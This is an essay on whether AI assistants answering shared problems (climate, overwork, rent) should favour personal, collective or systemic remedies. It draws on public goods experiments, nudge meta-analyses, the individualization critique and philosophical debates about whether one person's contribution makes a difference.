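# Should AI assistants steer users toward individual or collective action?

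## Collective action problems and the ways an assistant can answer them

Many of the problems people bring to AI assistants are problems other people have too. Climate change is the obvious example. Overwork and rent feel more private, but a nurse's workload depends on how many nurses the hospital employs, and a tenant's rent depends partly on what others in the city are willing to pay. An assistant can respond to a shared problem by suggesting things the user can do alone, things people can do together, or changes to the rules everyone acts under. Because one assistant talks to many millions of people, its usual choice among these could matter in a way that one friend's advice does not. Whether assistants should favor one of these options depends partly on facts about AI and partly on the much older question of why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it.

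Take three messages a user might send, with some of the replies open to an assistant.

| Request | Personal action | Collective action | Systemic remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What can I do about climate change?" | Fly less, insulate the house | Vote on the issue, join a campaign for a rail line | A carbon tax, a cleaner power grid |
| "My workload is burning me out, help me cope" | Learn to manage stress, turn down extra shifts | Take a joint request to management, bargain through a union | A staffing rule, a legal limit on hours |
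| "My landlord is raising the rent by 15%" | Check that the notice is valid, offer a longer lease for a smaller rise, look for a cheaper flat | Form a tenants' association and bargain as a building | A cap on yearly increases, more housing |

Personal action is something a user does alone within the existing rules. Collective action is something people do together to change a shared outcome, such as voting, organising, protesting or bargaining. A systemic remedy is a change in rules, prices, institutions or infrastructure. The line between personal and collective action is not always clear. Voting counts as collective even though each person votes alone, because a vote only has an effect when added to others. Haggling with a landlord is personal when one tenant does it, but becomes collective when twelve households send a spokesperson. Similarly, a nurse's quiet refusal of extra shifts becomes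 industrial action if the whole ward agrees to do the same.

### A game with four players

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone does better if all contribute, but each does better by holding back or going alone. The standard illustration is the public goods game. Four players each hold 10 units of money, and each decides in private how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, whoever paid in. (The ratios come from CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom exercise in which students start with 20 tokens and play ten rounds.)

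If all four players put in everything, the pot of 40 grows to 64 and each ends with 16. If nobody puts in anything, each keeps 10. If three put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing, the pot of 30 grows to 48 and everybody gets 12 from it. The defector also keeps the original 10 and ends with 22. A player who contributes everything while the other three contribute nothing does worst of all, ending with 4 while the others end with 14 each.

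Write $g$ for a player's own contribution and $G$ for the total in the pot. The player's earnings are then

$$10 - g + 0.4\,G.$$

Whatever the others do, a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the other three players gain 1.2 between them. A player who cares only about money should therefore give nothing, and four such players end with 10 each when they could have had 16 by contributing everything. This conflict between individual and group interest exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and 4. Below 1, contributing shrinks the total, so nobody should do it. Above 4, each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the giver, so even purely selfish players would contribute everything.

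More information would not help these players, because they already know the rules. Garrett Cullity's 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Free Rider Problem*, uses this point to distinguish collective action problems from coordination problems. Two friends who agree to meet "at the cathedral" but go to different cathedrals have a coordination problem, because they want the same thing and lack only the knowledge of which cathedral the other meant. Real cases can mix the two. Tenants who would bargain together may not know that their neighbours have received the same letter, and an assistant could help with that part just by suggesting that the user ask them.

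The three requests fit the definition to different degrees. The rent request involves a collective action problem among the tenants, each of whom would like a lower rent but would prefer that somebody else take on the landlord. Between the tenants and the landlord, there is simply a conflict over money. Overwork is similar to the tenants' problem, because a whole office might prefer to go home at six, but the first person to leave takes a risk. Climate change is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is a free rider problem among nations, all of which will ultimately be worse off than if all had cut emissions. Among individuals, it seems not to be a collective action problem at all but, in the entry's words, "worse than that", because the old and rich people who emit now pass most of the harm to the young and to the future poor. This is probably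 less true for a user of twenty, who can expect to live through decades of warming, but it is a good reason not to tell every user that they would benefit from cutting emissions if everyone else did too.

### Why some groups manage it

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interest, even when they agree unanimously about what it is, unless the group is small or there is coercion or "some other special device". Social scientists had previously taken it for granted that people with a common interest would act on it. Ostrom noted that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

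The collective action problem applies to organising as much as to any other contribution. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *Collective action*, used the example of a farmer deciding whether to pay dues to an organisation that lobbies for a tariff. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays, and his dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A tenant thinking about joining a tenants' association is in the same position. Olson saw two ways out. The first is to keep the group small, so that each member gets a larger share of the benefit of acting. With identical members, that share is a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. The second is what he called selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. An example is the cheap insurance that comes with some memberships.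 Established and well-placed groups have these incentives more often, which is one reason physicians organise early and the unemployed are organised hardly anywhere. On this reasoning, advice to organise with others is much more promising for tenants in a building with twelve flats than for people trying to protect the atmosphere.

The best-known example of a collective action problem comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Each herder on an open pasture gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder adds animals until the grass is gone. Boyd and Richerson (2018), in *Tragedy revisited*, called the argument "clear and powerful, but wrong". As a counterexample, they cited the Turkana, East African pastoralists among whom hundreds of warriors cooperate in raids without police or courts, because the community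 punishes cowards and deserters. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had already made a broader case against it in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found that groups often govern shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems without state regulation or private ownership, provided they have clear boundaries, rules that fit local needs and that users help to make, monitoring, and some way of settling disputes. These findings don't transfer easily to the climate because, as Boyd and Richerson pointed out, the hardest problems spill over into many societies that share few norms or political institutions.

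Laboratory evidence also falls between Olson's pessimism and the village success stories. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) ran the four-player game with 20 tokens and the same return of 0.4. By the tenth and last round, between 53 and 75 percent of players gave nothing and the rest gave little. In another condition, players could see what each other player had given and could pay to reduce someone's earnings. Players readily punished free riders, and average contributions held at between 50 and 95 percent of what players had, although the option should have made no difference if players were purely selfish, since none would pay to punish. When groups stayed the same and players could punish, 82.5 percent gave everything in the final round.

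A much larger experiment suggests that early contributions strongly affect whether a group keeps cooperating. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, which seldom converged. Once about 60 percent of players gave more than the average in the first few rounds, contributions were very likely to be high at the end. What the others gave in one round changed a player's own contribution in the next almost one for one. The money mattered to the players, who earned between $3.75 and $11.09 in a region where rural incomes are about $2 a day, but the game was artificial and involved no real dispute, such as one with a landlord. Still, if people give according to what they think others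 will give, then a user's beliefs about the neighbours matter, and an assistant that offers only solo measures does not change those beliefs.

### Cause, responsibility and remedy

Responses to shared problems often conflate three separate questions: what caused the problem, who is responsible for it, and what would help. Suppose a nurse is exhausted because the hospital has left four posts vacant. Responsibility may lie with the hospital's managers or with whoever cut their budget, and people can argue about that for years. A doctor's appointment and two nights of proper sleep might help the nurse this week.

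Who caused a problem does not determine who can remedy it. Advice about sleep can help the nurse even though the hospital caused her problem, so giving it is not necessarily an insult. Nor does the fact that sleep helps mean that she was managing her life badly. A person who did cause a small part of a problem, as most people in rich countries have with climate change, may be unable to do nearly enough about it alone.

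Olson usefully sorted remedies by whether the interest at stake is personal or common. People usually advance purely personal interests best by acting alone, and Olson remarked that there would be no point in forming an organisation to play solitaire. For a common interest, action without organisation either fails or falls short. The same worker can have both kinds of interest. She shares an interest in the wage rate with other workers, but she also has an individual interest in her own income, which depends on how many hours she works as well. Similarly, the nurse has a personal interest in her sleep and shares an interest in staffing levels with the rest of the ward, so an answer that addresses only one leaves the other unaddressed.

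### Changing the game

Collective action and systemic change are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The public goods game shows the difference. Before any fine, a player gains 0.6 by holding back a unit. With a fine of 0.7 for each unit held back, the player loses 0.1 instead, so a perfectly selfish player will contribute everything. The fine is a systemic remedy that works by changing what each player gains. Nobody has to be generous, though somebody has to pay for the monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists changing the payoffs as one of three ways to solve a free rider problem. The other two are to change which actions are available, as when a village fences the pasture, and to change what people want, for example by spreading norms or building trust.

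But if the players have to campaign for the fine, they face Olson's problem again, since each would like the others to do the campaigning. Collective action is only one way to get a systemic remedy. A court can strike down a rent increase, and a hospital director may adopt a staffing rule because nurses keep resigning, each for private reasons. Collective action also doesn't have to aim at a rule, since neighbours who share a car change an outcome together without changing the law.

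Even when people know which rule would work, getting it adopted can be hard. The economist Matthew Jackson, who contributed to the same set of essays as Boyd and Richerson, wrote that taxes and cap-and-trade systems (which limit total emissions and let firms trade permits) can make the price of emitting carbon include its cost to the climate. He saw the main obstacles as political, because the gains fall unevenly and impatient citizens resist paying now for benefits decades away. So an assistant that answers the climate question with "a carbon tax" has named a respectable remedy, but to be useful it would also have to suggest a step the user can take toward one.

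### Frames, defaults and steering

An answer can frame a problem individually, as a matter of personal choices, or systemically, as a matter of the system in which people choose. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, called these the i-frame and the s-frame and argued that behavioural scientists, themselves included, had relied too much on the i-frame. An answer's remedy need not match its frame. For example, "Your ward is short of staff, and until that changes here is how to protect your sleep" combines a systemic frame with a personal remedy.

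A default is the answer an assistant gives when the user has not asked for a particular kind of remedy. Steering means shaping an answer so that the user becomes more likely to choose one kind of action, whether or not anyone intends it. A lopsided default that changes nobody's behaviour therefore does not steer. The proportion of an answer given to each option might be enough to steer the user. For example, a reply to the tenant might give six concrete tips for finding a cheaper flat, but only one line, without instructions, about perhaps getting involved in local housing politics. People disagree about whether any default could be neutral.

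The user's wording also matters. Someone who asks "What can I do about climate change?" is partly asking for a personal answer, because "I" refers to one person and "can" limits the reply to what that person has the power to do. That excludes enacting a carbon tax. An assistant that takes the question literally will list measures such as flying less and adding insulation, even if it has no view about politics. Voting and joining a campaign are also things one person can do, but they come to mind less readily than they would if the user asked "What can we do?" or "What would bring emissions down?" People say "What can I do?" about nearly everything, often from habit, so the phrase is weak evidence that they want only solo measures.

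"Help me cope" is stronger evidence of what the user wants. The user has treated the workload as fixed and asked for a way to bear it, so an assistant that suggests ways to manage stress is doing what the user asked. Whether it should also mention the staffing is an open question.

The message about the rent contains no question. The tenant might want a legal check, a draft letter to the landlord, a list of cheaper areas, the phone number of a tenants' union, or sympathy. The assistant's default therefore determines most of the first reply.

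## Individualization: the case against personal remedies for shared problems

Individualization means treating a problem with shared causes as a matter of personal responsibility and personal remedies. The political scientist Michael Maniates criticised it in his 2001 article "Individualization: Plant a Tree, Buy a Bike, Save the World?". He thought Americans who worried about the environment had learned to respond as consumers, by planting trees and buying greener products, and had almost forgotten they could act as citizens and change institutions together. One of his examples was Dr. Seuss's *The Lorax*. A manufacturer cuts down every tree and then gives a boy the last seed to plant, but nobody in the book considers regulating the manufacturer.

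Environmental scientists often write a society's environmental impact as population × affluence × technology. Maniates suggested a rival formula, in which impact depends on the quality of work, the meaningful alternatives open to consumers, and political creativity. The formula can't be used for calculations, but it draws attention to things that people can hardly change alone, such as whether commuters have a train to take.

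Two decades later, Chater and Loewenstein made a similar charge against their own field. Both had spent years working on measures such as nudges, which are changes to the way a choice is presented that leave the options and prices much as they were. A typical nudge is a letter that compares a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. *The i-frame and the s-frame* covers climate change, obesity, pensions, plastic waste and American health care, with much the same argument each time:

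1. Individual-frame measures have small effects on the problems they address.
2. Systemic measures have much larger effects.
3. Attention to individual-frame measures weakens support for systemic ones.
4. Firms that profit from the status quo promote the individual frame.

Chater and Loewenstein concluded that behavioural scientists should prioritize systemic reform. They were not writing about AI, but an assistant that answers the climate question with insulation tips is also offering an individual-frame measure, possibly to more people than any government letter reaches.

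If personal measures achieve little and systemic ones achieve a lot, systemic ones deserve priority, but personal ones could still be harmless extras. They do harm only if they take support or resources away from systemic measures, and experiments on whether they reduce support have had mixed results. Chater and Loewenstein treated the behaviour of firms as indirect evidence that support is lost, because firms that oppose reform have so consistently backed framing shared problems as individual ones.

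### How much nudges achieve

The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from government. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, by two large American nudge units (teams that apply behavioural science to public services). In nudge trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, it raised the share by 1.4 points, from about 17% to between 18% and 19%.

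In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) explained how such a gap can arise. The typical nudge trial published in a journal had 484 people in the treated group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. If the true effect is 1 point, most trials of that size will find nothing significant, but a few will find 7 or 8 points by luck. If researchers write up mainly the lucky ones, the published average will be several times too high. DellaVigna and Linos roughly estimated that a trial with no significant result had a one in ten chance of being published. The nudge units typically had about 10,000 people in a treated group and kept a record of every trial. In the final version of the paper, selective publication explains about 70 percent of the gap.

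Whether 1.4 points is small depends on what it costs. A city that rewords a million letters it was already going to send might get 14,000 more people to pay a fine on time, for almost nothing. DellaVigna and Linos also thought 1.4 points was probably a lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because the units could seldom change what happens to people who do nothing. Such changes, like an employer enrolling all staff in a pension unless they opt out, tend to have larger effects.

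Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of published nudge studies. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04 after they corrected for publication bias. A separate correction by Szászi and colleagues gave −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). For nudges that only gave information, which are the closest to an assistant's tips, Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate was 0.00, and the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not. For nudges that changed the structure of the choice, their estimate was 0.12. The evidence was inconclusive for those nudges and for nudges as a whole, so "no evidence" in the title does not mean that nudges have been shown to do nothing.

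Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected that neither the original average nor the corrected ones mean much. The largest food effect in the collection, 3.08, came from a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta when the portion was 50% larger. The smallest, −0.24, came from a study in which people picked an imaginary dinner from a menu that listed the vegetarian dishes separately. The average of the two, 1.42, would be useless to someone planning either change. The scientist who ran the pasta study replied that it had involved no nudging. Maier and colleagues had already found that effects varied and that some nudges might work, so the dispute is partly about emphasis.

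A narrower collection avoids some of this difficulty. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of climate-friendly behaviour, none of which used financial incentives. The uncorrected average effect was about 0.09 standard deviations in the desired direction. After correction for bias, it was zero. This result depends heavily on methods that treat larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias. When Hardaker and colleagues left those methods out, the data were inconclusive about whether the average effect was zero.

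All this supports the claim that individual-frame measures usually change behaviour only a little. But even a large change in behaviour may not solve the problem. In a Swiss trial, electricity suppliers put customers on a more expensive green tariff unless they opted out, and over 85 percent of individuals stayed on it for years, a very large effect for a nudge. *The i-frame and the s-frame* nevertheless predicts little effect on emissions, because the suppliers mostly reassigned existing green electricity.

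Insulating a house reduces its heating needs even if letters rarely persuade anyone to do it. A user who asks an assistant how to insulate a house has already decided to act, so the weak persuasive power of nudges is a poor guide to how useful the answer would be. Its usefulness depends on how much the insulation reduces heating needs.

### Whether systemic measures do more

The case for systemic measures rests mostly on case histories and comparisons between places. *The i-frame and the s-frame* reports that after San Jose, California, banned plastic bags, the number found in storm drains fell by 89 percent and average use fell from 3 bags per person to 0.3. Australia once had lower retirement savings than the United States. It then made saving universal, required substantial contributions from employers and employees, and prohibited almost all early withdrawals. It is now among the countries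 best prepared for retirement. Retirement saving has stagnated in the United States, where many firms adopted automatic enrolment but employees can still withdraw money.

The bag ban is persuasive, since it's hard to think what else would have cut bag use by 90 percent, though the figure doesn't count whatever shoppers carried instead. The Australian case is weaker because the two countries differ in many other ways. A third comparison in the paper seems unfair. Researchers had estimated that helping Americans choose better insurance plans could save $9 billion a year, and Chater and Loewenstein compare this with the more than $1 trillion a year that the American health system costs beyond comparable ones. But the trillion is the size of the problem rather than the measured result of a reform, which might recover only part of it.

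Randomized trials can't easily fill the gap. A researcher can send different letters to two halves of a city's taxpayers, but can't put only one half under a carbon tax. Economists can instead compare a region that changed its rules, before and after the change, with a similar region that didn't, or with a weighted mix of other regions. These methods can give good evidence about a particular law. But an average for systemic measures in general would have to combine bag bans with pension reforms, and would be at least as hard to interpret as one combining pasta with menus.

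Comparisons of individual and systemic measures may also hold the two to different standards. Nudges looked impressive until researchers counted the unsuccessful trials. Accounts of successful reforms have not faced a comparable test, and *The i-frame and the s-frame* concedes that many systemic policies miss their aim or backfire. Systemic measures plausibly do more than individual ones, and probably do for plastic bags, but the claim needs checking case by case. It also applies only to measures already in force. A user can't enact a bag ban, and any step they take towards one may have no effect.

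### Firms and the individual frame

The claim that firms promoted personal responsibility has good historical support. In the early 2000s, BP popularised the personal carbon footprint through its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, and nearly 300,000 people calculated theirs with BP's online tool in 2004. Beverage and packaging companies created and funded Keep America Beautiful, whose most famous advertisement ended, "People start pollution. People can stop it." *The i-frame and the s-frame* takes much of this history from a 2021 book by the climate scientist Michael Mann.

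In a 2021 paper, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's paid editorials in the *New York Times* with its internal documents and scientific publications. They found that the editorials focused disproportionately on consumers' "demand" for energy, which made customers look like the cause of global warming and oil companies look like mere suppliers.

The claim that these campaigns weakened support for regulation is harder to establish. BP also wanted a greener image, so its spending doesn't prove that it expected the carbon footprint to prevent a carbon tax, let alone that the campaign helped to prevent one. Industry also fights regulation more directly. Ten American states have passed laws that stop cities from banning plastic bags, which Chater and Loewenstein attribute to concerted lobbying. Such lobbying can work whether or not voters think litter is their own fault.

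Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, dismissed this part of the argument as a "conspiracy theory". Chater and Loewenstein, in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, replied that the argument requires no secret plan, because each firm separately pursues the publicity and lobbying that serve its interests, as ordinary economics would predict. This seems right, and it means the argument doesn't depend on executives being unusually wicked.

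But a frame that a company promoted for selfish reasons may still be accurate. Flying less reduces a person's emissions by the same amount whoever recommends it. Rejecting the advice because BP liked it would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. The same reasoning would also count against systemic remedies such as a carbon tax, because solar panel manufacturers stand to gain from it.

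When people have believed something on a company's word, learning who promoted the belief is a good reason to doubt it. Most households that sorted their plastic had no way to check what happened to it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, less than 10 percent of plastic has been recycled in the past 40 years. *The i-frame and the s-frame* cites internal documents from the 1970s as evidence that the industry knew recycling at scale would never pay.

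Knowing where a message came from can also suggest what it leaves out. People can stop dropping bottles, but manufacturers can also sell returnable ones. An assistant trained on decades of such messages might have absorbed their emphasis on individual action along with their facts, though only tests of its answers could show that.

### Complements or rivals

Hallsworth, Sunstein and Thaler were among the commentators who thought Chater and Loewenstein's concerns were misplaced or overstated. One objection from practitioners is that they always intended behavioural policy to complement regulation. A 2010 British government report that led to the country's nudge unit described behavioural science as a way to improve conventional policy tools and explicitly rejected the idea that it was simply an alternative to legislation. Advisers also used behavioural evidence about how strongly food cues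 affect eating to argue that relying on exercise alone to tackle obesity would probably fail.

Politicians sometimes had other hopes. *The i-frame and the s-frame* quotes a talk in which David Cameron, who set up the nudge unit as prime minister, said that behavioural economics could change people in ways that government "bullying" and "badgering" could not. Both accounts may well be accurate, since officials can regard a nudge as an additional tool while a minister hopes it will spare him from raising a tax. Intentions don't settle the dispute, because a measure designed to complement regulation could still reduce support for it, and one designed as a substitute might have no effect on support.

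A deeper objection is that the individual and structural frames are not really alternatives. Brownstein, Kelly and Madva (2021), in *Individualism, Structuralism, and Climate Change*, gave the example of Italy's €500 grants for city-dwellers who buy bicycles or e-scooters. The grant encourages individuals to travel differently, but it is also a government subsidy that changes what travel costs. They argued that individuals and structures shape each other, so each structural reform needs particular individual changes to bring it about, and each individual change needs structures that make it possible. They cited US Prohibition as a reform that produced enough backlash to undo it.

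They compared the two frames to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People see only one animal at a time, although every line belongs to both. Chater and Loewenstein used similar perceptual evidence to argue that adopting one frame makes the other hard to see. These views are compatible, because a problem can have both personal and systemic aspects while a person thinking about one overlooks the other. If so, an answer that mentions both might help, though it might not if it gives six personal tips and then one vague line about politics.

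Much of the disagreement also comes from the word "individual". The individual changes Brownstein and colleagues wanted included activism and voting as well as diet and travel. Activism and voting are forms of collective action, which Maniates accused environmentalists of neglecting. He could accept that structures change only when individuals act and still object to a list of tips that was only about shopping. The case against individualization is therefore strongest against answers that offer only solo measures, and much weaker against answers that begin with what one person can do and include joining others.

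In their response to the commentaries, Chater and Loewenstein gave two explanations for why social problems persist. On the "good faith" explanation, everybody wants to solve the problem but nobody knows how, or people can't agree. The "conflictual" explanation is that the remedy is often known in general terms, but those who would lose from it block it. They thought behavioural scientists too often assume good faith. Their main example was smoking. Early evidence showed the harm and the broad remedies were relatively uncontroversial, but tobacco companies fought both the science and the measures. The remedies they listed were taxes and bans combined with large public information campaigns, so even this example does not show that systemic measures work best alone.

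The three requests to an assistant also differ in whether somebody who could fix the problem has a reason not to. The tenant's landlord could lower the rent but would lose income. A hospital may be short of nurses because managers want to save money, or because it can't find any to hire. Advice to organise makes most sense when somebody has such a reason, and an assistant often can't tell from one message whether anyone does.

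The commentators Johnson and Dana accepted that regulation usually changes behaviour more than nudging, but warned, "Poor nudging can waste resources; poor regulation can lay waste to us all." Chater and Loewenstein agreed that caution was necessary. They added that some of the worst regulation is written by the interests it is supposed to restrain, and that democratic debate, rather than expert decree, should decide how far to limit people's choices. An assistant that recommends one law to everyone would be hard to reconcile with that last point, even if the law were good.

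In later work with a colleague, the two called for research on how to design, introduce and explain systemic measures, with less reliance on randomized trials. They cited a laboratory market in which participants at first opposed a congestion charge but supported it after experiencing the benefits. If voters behave similarly, polls taken before a reform will understate how much people would like it afterwards. They also wanted to know what leads people to campaign at all, given Olson's problem that campaigners bear the burden now while everyone shares the benefits later. Better nudges and better-designed taxes don't remove that problem.

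## Whether one person's contribution matters, and what a person owes

In the public goods game, every unit a player puts in the pot earns each of the four players 0.4 units, so players know exactly how much a contribution helps the others. Somebody who skips a Sunday drive or joins a march usually has no such figure. Olson's farmer had a selfish reason not to pay his dues, since he would get the higher price whether or not he paid. A person who cares a great deal about others may instead doubt that the contribution would help anybody at all. If it wouldn't, an assistant that answers "What can I do about climate change?" with a list of things to give up is recommending pointless sacrifices.

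### A Sunday drive

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked whether people have a moral obligation to reduce their own greenhouse gas emissions. His main example was taking a gas-guzzling SUV out on a Sunday afternoon just for fun, and he concluded that this is not wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Climate change results from the emissions of billions of people over many decades.
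2. One drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the harm. The floods and droughts will come even if the driver stays at home, and the drive would not bring them about without everyone else's emissions.
3. The drive therefore causes no harm.
4. No other defensible moral principle forbids it.
5. So the driver has no duty to stay at home.

APA's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016) applies the second step to a single victim, someone badly injured thirty-five years from now in a flood that climate change has made worse. We can't blame one driver for the injury, because we can't say that the flood would have been avoided without that driver's emissions.

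Sinnott-Armstrong recognised that the test in the second step is too strict to cover every case. Suppose three people are enough to push an occupied car off a cliff, and five are already pushing. A sixth person's push is neither necessary nor sufficient to send the car over, but Sinnott-Armstrong counted it as a cause because the sixth person, unlike the Sunday driver, intends harm and is doing something unusual. Oddly, this makes the driver's innocence depend partly on how many other people drive.

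For the fourth step, Sinnott-Armstrong went through a long list of moral principles and rejected each one. A familiar one, based on the question "What if everyone did that?", forbids too much. It would be a disaster if nobody had children, yet a person who has none does nothing wrong. He still allowed that it is morally better not to waste fuel, that public criticism of wasteful driving may be justified, and that people who regularly drive wastefully should perhaps feel ashamed.

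He didn't think people could ignore climate change, either. He thought governments have a duty to act because they can make a difference, and that the real obligation of individuals is to get them to do it. A person could enjoy the drive while campaigning for a law against it. An assistant that accepted this view would, by default, suggest political action first. It might praise a user for driving less, but it would not present this as something the user owes to anyone.

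### The same doubt about votes and marches

But the second step applies equally to politics. If a candidate wins by 8,000 votes, no single vote was necessary or sufficient for the victory. The same is true of one marcher in a crowd of 50,000, or one person's letter to a minister. If this is enough to cancel the duty to stay at home, it also cancels the duty to press governments.

The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman treated voting and recycling alike in *The planet won't notice you recycle, and your vote doesn't count*. They put the narrow economic value of one vote at zero, because it is so unlikely to decide anything, but they recommended both voting and recycling anyway.

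Sinnott-Armstrong could defend the difference in a few ways. He could say that the political duty is to keep up an effort over many years, which might achieve something even if one letter doesn't. But a lifetime of driving also adds up to far more than one Sunday drive. He could say that campaigners influence other people, though drivers and cyclists sometimes do too. Or he could say that a political act has a small chance of a very large effect. This seems right to me as a reason to vote in a close election, but it replaces the original test, and the new test must then apply to the Sunday drive as well.

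### One purchase in a hundred

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, proposed such a test on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He argued that many contributions that seem to do nothing have a small chance of triggering something large. Suppose one purchase in every $k$ triggers a change of size $k \times h$, where $h$ is the harm of producing one item. A buyer who knows nothing else has a chance of $1/k$ of triggering it, so the expected effect of the purchase is

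$$\frac{1}{k}\times kh + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\times 0 = h.$$

Suppose a shop orders a batch of 100 chickens for every full hundred it sells in a month. If 4,237 people each buy a chicken, the shop orders 42 batches, and it would have ordered 42 even if one of them had not bought one. If exactly 4,300 people buy one, the shop orders 43 batches, and any one of them could have reduced the order to 42 by not buying. A customer who can't predict the total has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 100 chickens to the order. On average, each purchase adds one chicken, the same as if the shop ordered them one at a time.

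The effect of buying a chicken depends on the day's total sales, not on the buyer's place in the queue. Kagan pointed out that if the hundredth customer had walked past, the next one would have triggered the order instead. He allowed an exception for buyers with special information. If the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption" phone to say that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, and the shop orders in crates of 25, one more purchase changes nothing and Kagan's argument gives no reason to avoid it.

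The Sunday drive is simpler in one respect, because its emissions don't depend on a shop reordering. *Quantifying the potential for climate change mitigation of consumption options* (Ivanova, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of 0.23 kg of carbon dioxide per kilometre for private motor travel. At that rate, a 100-kilometre drive emits about 23 kg, and an SUV probably emits more. Whether 23 kg harms anyone is much harder to say. *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) reports the philosopher John Broome's argument that it might cause a tornado or prevent one. Because storms and droughts become more frequent as greenhouse gases accumulate, it is slightly more likely to cause one than to prevent one, so the expected harm is above zero.

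This undermines the inference that a drive does no harm worth worrying about because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the overall harm, but it doesn't show that the drive is wrong. A consequentialist still has to weigh a very small expected harm against an afternoon's pleasure, which may be greater for some drives.

### When the odds are worse than one in *k*

The weak point in Kagan's formula is $p$, the probability of triggering the change. The expected effect is $p \times k \times h$, which equals $h$ only when $p$ is $1/k$. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argued that in real markets we often know enough to put $p$ far below $1/k$.

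His example was Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 5,000 more the next month. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, a buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000. Richard's sales record rules that out. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. Real sales can be more erratic than a bell curve, but they would have to be far more erratic for a purchase to add one shirt on average.

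Budolfson thought meat was similar, because supermarkets and wholesalers always have some surplus, which can absorb a single purchase before it affects the farm. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land, finances and the price of feed. Even if one shopper moved the price of cattle by a cent, few ranchers would change the size of their herds.

He was right that no formula can give the answer without facts about the supply chain. But the T-shirt case depends on a detail in one of his footnotes, that the shirts fall apart after a month and Richard has to restock from nothing. A shop that can keep its unsold stock needs a smaller delivery next time, so each missing sale brings the next cut in orders closer. Meat is somewhere in between because it spoils, though a shop that throws away more every week has a reason to order less. The effects of individual purchases must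 also add up to the total effect. If a large enough fall in sales would shrink production, and most of the early purchases have almost no effect, then purchases nearer the threshold must have more than the average effect. A customer who doesn't know how near the threshold is therefore can't assume that their purchase has no effect.

Budolfson's other example, electricity, is less convincing. He argued that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power stations produce. But a grid stores little electricity, so generation has to follow use closely, and it's hard to see how small reductions in use could keep having no effect on generation.

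Both arguments matter for a flight. The plane will almost certainly leave whether or not one passenger books, but airlines add and remove flights according to how full they are. An honest assistant would therefore describe the usual emissions figure for a long flight as an average share, and say that cancelling one booking probably has no effect on emissions but occasionally has a very large one. A single passenger's doubts about making a difference apply less to an assistant that gives the same advice to many thousands of an airline's customers.

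### Helping without making a difference

Some cases may have no threshold. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they could put in a cart for them. Each man will get an equal share, so one pint adds a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, to what he drinks. Nobody seems able to feel the difference a drop makes, but if everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men get no water.

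Kagan denied that such cases are possible. He used another of Parfit's examples, a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice. The victim says he is not in pain when all the switches are off, but says he is when all are on. His answer must change at some point as the switches are turned on, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. Each person who flips a switch therefore risks flipping such a switch.

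Julia Nefsky disputed this in a 2011 reply to Kagan. One reason for doubt is that words such as "pain" have vague boundaries. Someone who removes grains from a heap of sand will at some point stop calling it a heap, but the last grain removed need not have made an important difference. Likewise, the victim may start saying "yes" at switch 312 because he has to start somewhere.

Nefsky's own solution, in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), was that an act can help even if it makes no difference. She distinguished causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from superfluous ones. On her account, adding a pint can help as long as the men might still go thirsty partly because too few people added water. It no longer helps once the cart is certain to carry enough.

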